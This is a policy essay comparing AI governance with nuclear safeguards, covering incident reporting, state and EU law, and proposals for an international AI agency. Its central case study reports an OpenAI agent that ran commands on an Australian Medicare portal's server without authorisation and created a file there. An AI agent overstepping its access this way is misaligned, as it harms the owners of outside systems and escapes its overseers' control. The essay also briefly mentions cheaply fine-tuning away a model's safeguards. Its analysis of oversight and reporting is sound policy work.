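| Knows who the developers are | Yes, for the largest models on its market | Partly, through state laws | Yes, for public services | No register |
| Can compel records | Yes | Partly, through state laws and investigations | Yes | No power specific to AI |
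| Can admit inspectors | Yes, to examine the model | Only if the company agrees | Yes | Only if the company agrees |
| Can punish | Fines, removal from the market | State fines, general law | Fines, suspension of services | General law |
| Legal access for foreign bodies | Commission may share information with foreign regulators | None | None | None |

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can then request the technical documents the developer must keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint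 outside experts to do so, and they may use the developer's interface or get access to the source code. It can also order a model off the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Euratom's powers over nuclear companies are similar, but they depend on where the plant is, whereas those under the AI Act depend on where the company sells its model. The Commission can question an American developer about a model on the European market, but it has no right to enter a data centre in Texas. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

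The register of large models also leaves out people who make a published model more dangerous by altering it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Training on that scale falls far below the Act's thresholds, so regulators would know the original developer but not the person who altered the model.

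In the United States, the binding rules on large developers come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. California can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

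None of these states could answer to a foreign government for its companies, because the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. California's officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't provide for sending them abroad.

### The White House accord

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining the most advanced models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

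The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor will check it independently. A committee of independent board members will review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The board committees aim to meet by the same date.

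Another law firm's briefing, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". A nuclear fuel company reports to the NRC, which can inspect the plant and pass the figures to the IAEA, whereas under the accord the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, so the government may have nothing to pass on. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

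The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel testimony and documents. Its investigation of several leading AI companies is likely to require both from executives. But such an investigation examines possible past wrongdoing, while a safeguards system needs every operator to report the same figures every month, whether or not anyone suspects it of anything.

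### China, Britain and the question of which state answers

China's government probably has the strongest control over its own developers. Under rules from 2023, companies whose public AI services can influence opinion must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. Officials can inspect a provider, demand an explanation of its training data and methods, and suspend the service. These rules don't cover models that companies develop and use only internally. A 2021 law also forbids firms in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

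Beijing could therefore answer for its companies if it wanted to, but foreign governments would learn only what it chose to report. The IAEA has the same problem in countries where the government runs the reactors, so it takes its own measurements. No outside body has the right to take measurements at a Chinese AI developer.

Britain has no law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute has tested many of them, but under voluntary agreements with the companies. The question of which government is responsible rarely arises in nuclear safeguards, because a plant stands in one country, whose government answers for it whoever owns it. The question does arise for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, a parent company in California, and models running in data centres in many countries.

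Negotiators could divide the responsibility. The country where a data centre is located would answer for the chips, much as it would for a plant's uranium, and the country where the developer is based would answer for its models, training runs and incidents. This leaves some room for evasion, because moving a company's headquarters is much easier than moving an enrichment plant.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

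On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. This one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

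The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands, without an account or password, on the server of a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government that its review had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

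OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email.

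| Period | Length | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had no clear duty to tell Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning stayed inside Services Australia |

*Dates from Information Age; lengths are arithmetic.*

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, so he had an opportunity to raise the matter earlier. Australian police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing law.

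### What reporting through Washington would have changed

Even if American law had required OpenAI to report such incidents to the federal government, and Washington had promised to inform any country affected, the first 54 days would have been no shorter, because the company had not yet noticed the incident. A duty to monitor agents and review their logs promptly might have shortened them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

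The duty would have helped most in the next period. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, and the US government had taken another three days to pass the report on, the Australian government would have learned of the breach on 18 August, 60 days after it happened instead of 92. The last nine days would also have been shortened, provided the message went to a named official rather than a public inbox.

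However, a reporting duty has to cover the incident. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that reads files of health statistics probably meets neither test. The nuclear duty to send a special report applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. An equivalent for AI would have to apply whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission.

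The closest nuclear model for the second step is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, rather than a safeguards agreement. Governments adopted it after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. It requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, other countries that an accident may affect, and it expressly covers accidents at facilities of companies under the state's jurisdiction. A similar convention for AI would need a list of contacts and a definition of an incident, but no inspectors or account of model weights.

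Reporting through the home state also has the drawback that this state learns of other countries' security weaknesses first. OpenAI's message to Australia described a working way into a government server. If the server had been Chinese, the US government would have learned of the weakness before China's did, and American intelligence agencies might have preferred to keep it quiet. A convention could reduce this risk by having the company notify both governments at the same time, which would also remove a step from the reporting chain.

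Australia plans to regulate AI companies directly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report, says that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator able to impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify a government. The official text is more cautious than Albanese's announcement and recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows AI incidents.

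A direct duty like this would have covered the same 29 days without involving Washington. It works on companies that want Australian customers, as OpenAI plainly does. It would have little effect on a developer with no business in Australia, or one that a hostile government protected. In those cases, only the developer's own government could make it report.

### How a voluntary offer for AI could work

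The United States could make an offer for AI modeled on INFCIRC/288, its nuclear agreement with the IAEA. No government has proposed the version described below, but each part of it has a nuclear counterpart.

The Commerce Department, which already regulates chip exports, would begin by listing data centres and developers separately, because developers often train models in data centres that belong to someone else. The data centre list might include every site with at least 10,000 chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100. On the same assumptions as before, a site of that size needs about 11 months to do 10²⁶ operations. The developer list might use California's threshold and include every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

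The government would next exclude activities of direct national security significance. This is harder for data centres than for nuclear plants, because military and civilian customers can use the same model in the same building. If one classified contract took a whole data centre off the list, most large sites might eventually disappear from it. The exclusion should therefore apply to particular halls or servers. The government would also have to say how many chips it had excluded, so that outsiders could judge how much the list left out.

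An outside body would then choose from the lists. The IAEA could not do this without a new mandate, since its Statute deals with atomic energy. A small technical secretariat, with staff from several countries' AI institutes, could make the first selections. The secretariat would have to treat competing companies alike, as INFCIRC/288 requires for fuel plants.

Most of the selected companies would only report, and the secretariat would visit a few.

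| Level | What the outside body would receive | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Name, place and approximate size | Satellite images, company announcements |
| Reporting | Regular chip inventories, large training runs, serious incidents | Chipmakers' sales records, reports from affected countries |
| Inspected | Visits to the site, repeated segments of training, confidential tests of models | Signed replies from chips, meters, the company's records |

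Finally, a domestic rule would have to bind the companies. In nuclear law, 10 CFR Part 75 does this through the licence that every commercial plant needs. AI developers have no comparable licence, so Congress would have to require listed companies to report and to admit visitors. It would also have to provide for warrants when an owner refused entry and protect the information from publication. If the White House turned its accord into law, that law could supply part of this rule by requiring auditors to send their findings to the Commerce Department as well as to the board.

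### What the American nuclear record predicts

An AI offer would probably take years to come into force. Thirteen years passed between President Johnson's nuclear offer and the agreement's entry into force. AI can change a lot in that time. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, less than thirteen years before December 2026. An AI offer would therefore have to leave its thresholds and technical details to documents that officials could change quickly, as the Subsidiary Arrangements do for nuclear plants.

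Reporting would probably outlast inspections, since four NRC licensees still report to the IAEA but none hosts regular inspections. Inspecting an AI developer would also achieve little if no rule limited what the developer could do.

A list that depends on several agencies also goes out of date. Companies can now build large data centres in a year or two, about as long as one update of the nuclear list waited for approval. To avoid this, sites could join the list automatically once they passed the size limit, unless the government excluded them.

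An AI offer would need a different purpose from the nuclear offer, because no other country would have obligations for it to match. The most plausible purpose is an exchange in which China made the same offer, much as Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other.

### Objections to treating AI like nuclear material

No treaty requires governments to answer abroad for private AI companies, which is the most obvious objection to the idea. The NPT doesn't require nuclear-weapon states to offer plants for safeguards either, but it created the pressure that led them to do so. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks that neither supporters nor critics of the comparison should expect too much from it. Her *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to build the first international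 nuclear authority. Governments then adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof. The lack of an AI treaty today is therefore a weak reason to think one is impossible, though any treaty would probably be modest.

Exempting the leading states is a more serious problem. The NPT exempts five countries and still covers most of the world's non-weapon states. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Gomes, the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. A treaty that exempted both would apply to about a tenth of the total. The system would then have to rely mainly on voluntary offers, which are only a supplement in nuclear safeguards.

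The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for applying the same rules to all members, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States. According to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a member can also request a challenge inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, which that country may not refuse. No member has ever requested one, however. American law also allows the president to deny one on national security grounds, so a powerful country can keep an exclusion in its own law even when a treaty's rules are equal.

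Wasil and colleagues also report that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. That rejection is probably the best guide to how the US government would respond if AI companies objected to foreign inspectors. The nuclear agreement with the IAEA came with detailed protection for company secrets, and nuclear companies needed foreign customers who cared about safeguards. American AI companies have less to gain from admitting inspectors, unless foreign governments make it a condition of access to their markets.

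The objection I find hardest to answer concerns knowledge, and it needs no treaty to make it true.

Röhrlich notes that states largely controlled the risky nuclear technology of the 1950s, while industry drives AI. The AEC's own laboratories had developed much of what it regulated. OpenAI, by contrast, found the Medicare breach by searching its own records of billions of runs, and no government could have searched them without the company's help. A state that answers for such a company mostly passes on what the company tells it. NUMEC's regulators understood the technology well, but they were in a similar position once the company's records proved too poor to explain its losses.

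### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government's published wording defines "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

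The channel depends on powers that the American government lacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country, which would cover a case like the Medicare breach.

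Such a channel could be useful even if neither side fully trusted the other's reports. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether the US government had attacked it. An early message from Washington naming the company and describing what the agent had been asked to do would give Chinese investigators something to compare with their own evidence. A message sent only after China had discovered the break-in would be much less convincing.

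Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

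The two countries are also still competing. Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Both judgements seem right about inspections. An incident channel would require much less, because each side would disclose only events that the other might discover anyway.

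### Evaluators inside companies

Companies have also offered access themselves. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company who could read its incident logs might have learned about the Medicare breach weeks before the Australian government did.

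It is unclear whether such a person could have told Canberra. An IAEA inspector works for the Agency, reports to it and has legal immunity, but an evaluator who is there under a pledge has only the rights that the company grants, and the company can withdraw them. In October, the Australian parliamentary committee proposed a stronger version, in which the government would place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Australia could impose this on a company's Australian operations, but the relevant logs and engineers would mostly be in the United States.

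Governments could make the pledges more useful without a treaty. The American government could approve the evaluators and require a copy of any report on a serious incident. Companies could agree not to dismiss an evaluator without giving the government their reasons. Evaluators from a few allied countries could then join the teams, as IAEA and Euratom inspectors have worked together in European plants.

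### Proposals for an international agency

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" involve an institution that would set safety standards and check compliance. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues for a multilateral body that works like the IAEA, partly because poorer countries depend on models others have trained. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues is closer to how safeguards treat companies. Their proposed organisation would certify governments, not firms, according to how well they regulated AI. Members would refuse to import products that depended on AI from countries without a certificate, which would give governments a commercial reason to regulate their developers properly.

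In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) values the IAEA's ability to inspect and supply trusted information, but warns that enforcement depends on the great powers. In one of his examples of failed enforcement, Russia protected Syria in the Security Council after inspectors found that Syria had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Enforcement would be harder with AI, because the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have a veto. Reporting either one to the Security Council would probably bring publicity but no sanctions.

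*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023), by the six-layer verification plan's lead author, suggests a way to begin despite these obstacles. It observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards first covered research reactors and only later all of a state's nuclear facilities. American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, with legal powers that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

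The history supports him, but as Baker notes, governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb under the weaker system. A limited system for AI might also have to fail publicly before governments expanded it, and the Medicare breach suggests how they may respond to a small failure. It persuaded Australia to plan a law and a regulator within five months, while the United States, where the company is based, still relies on a voluntary accord.
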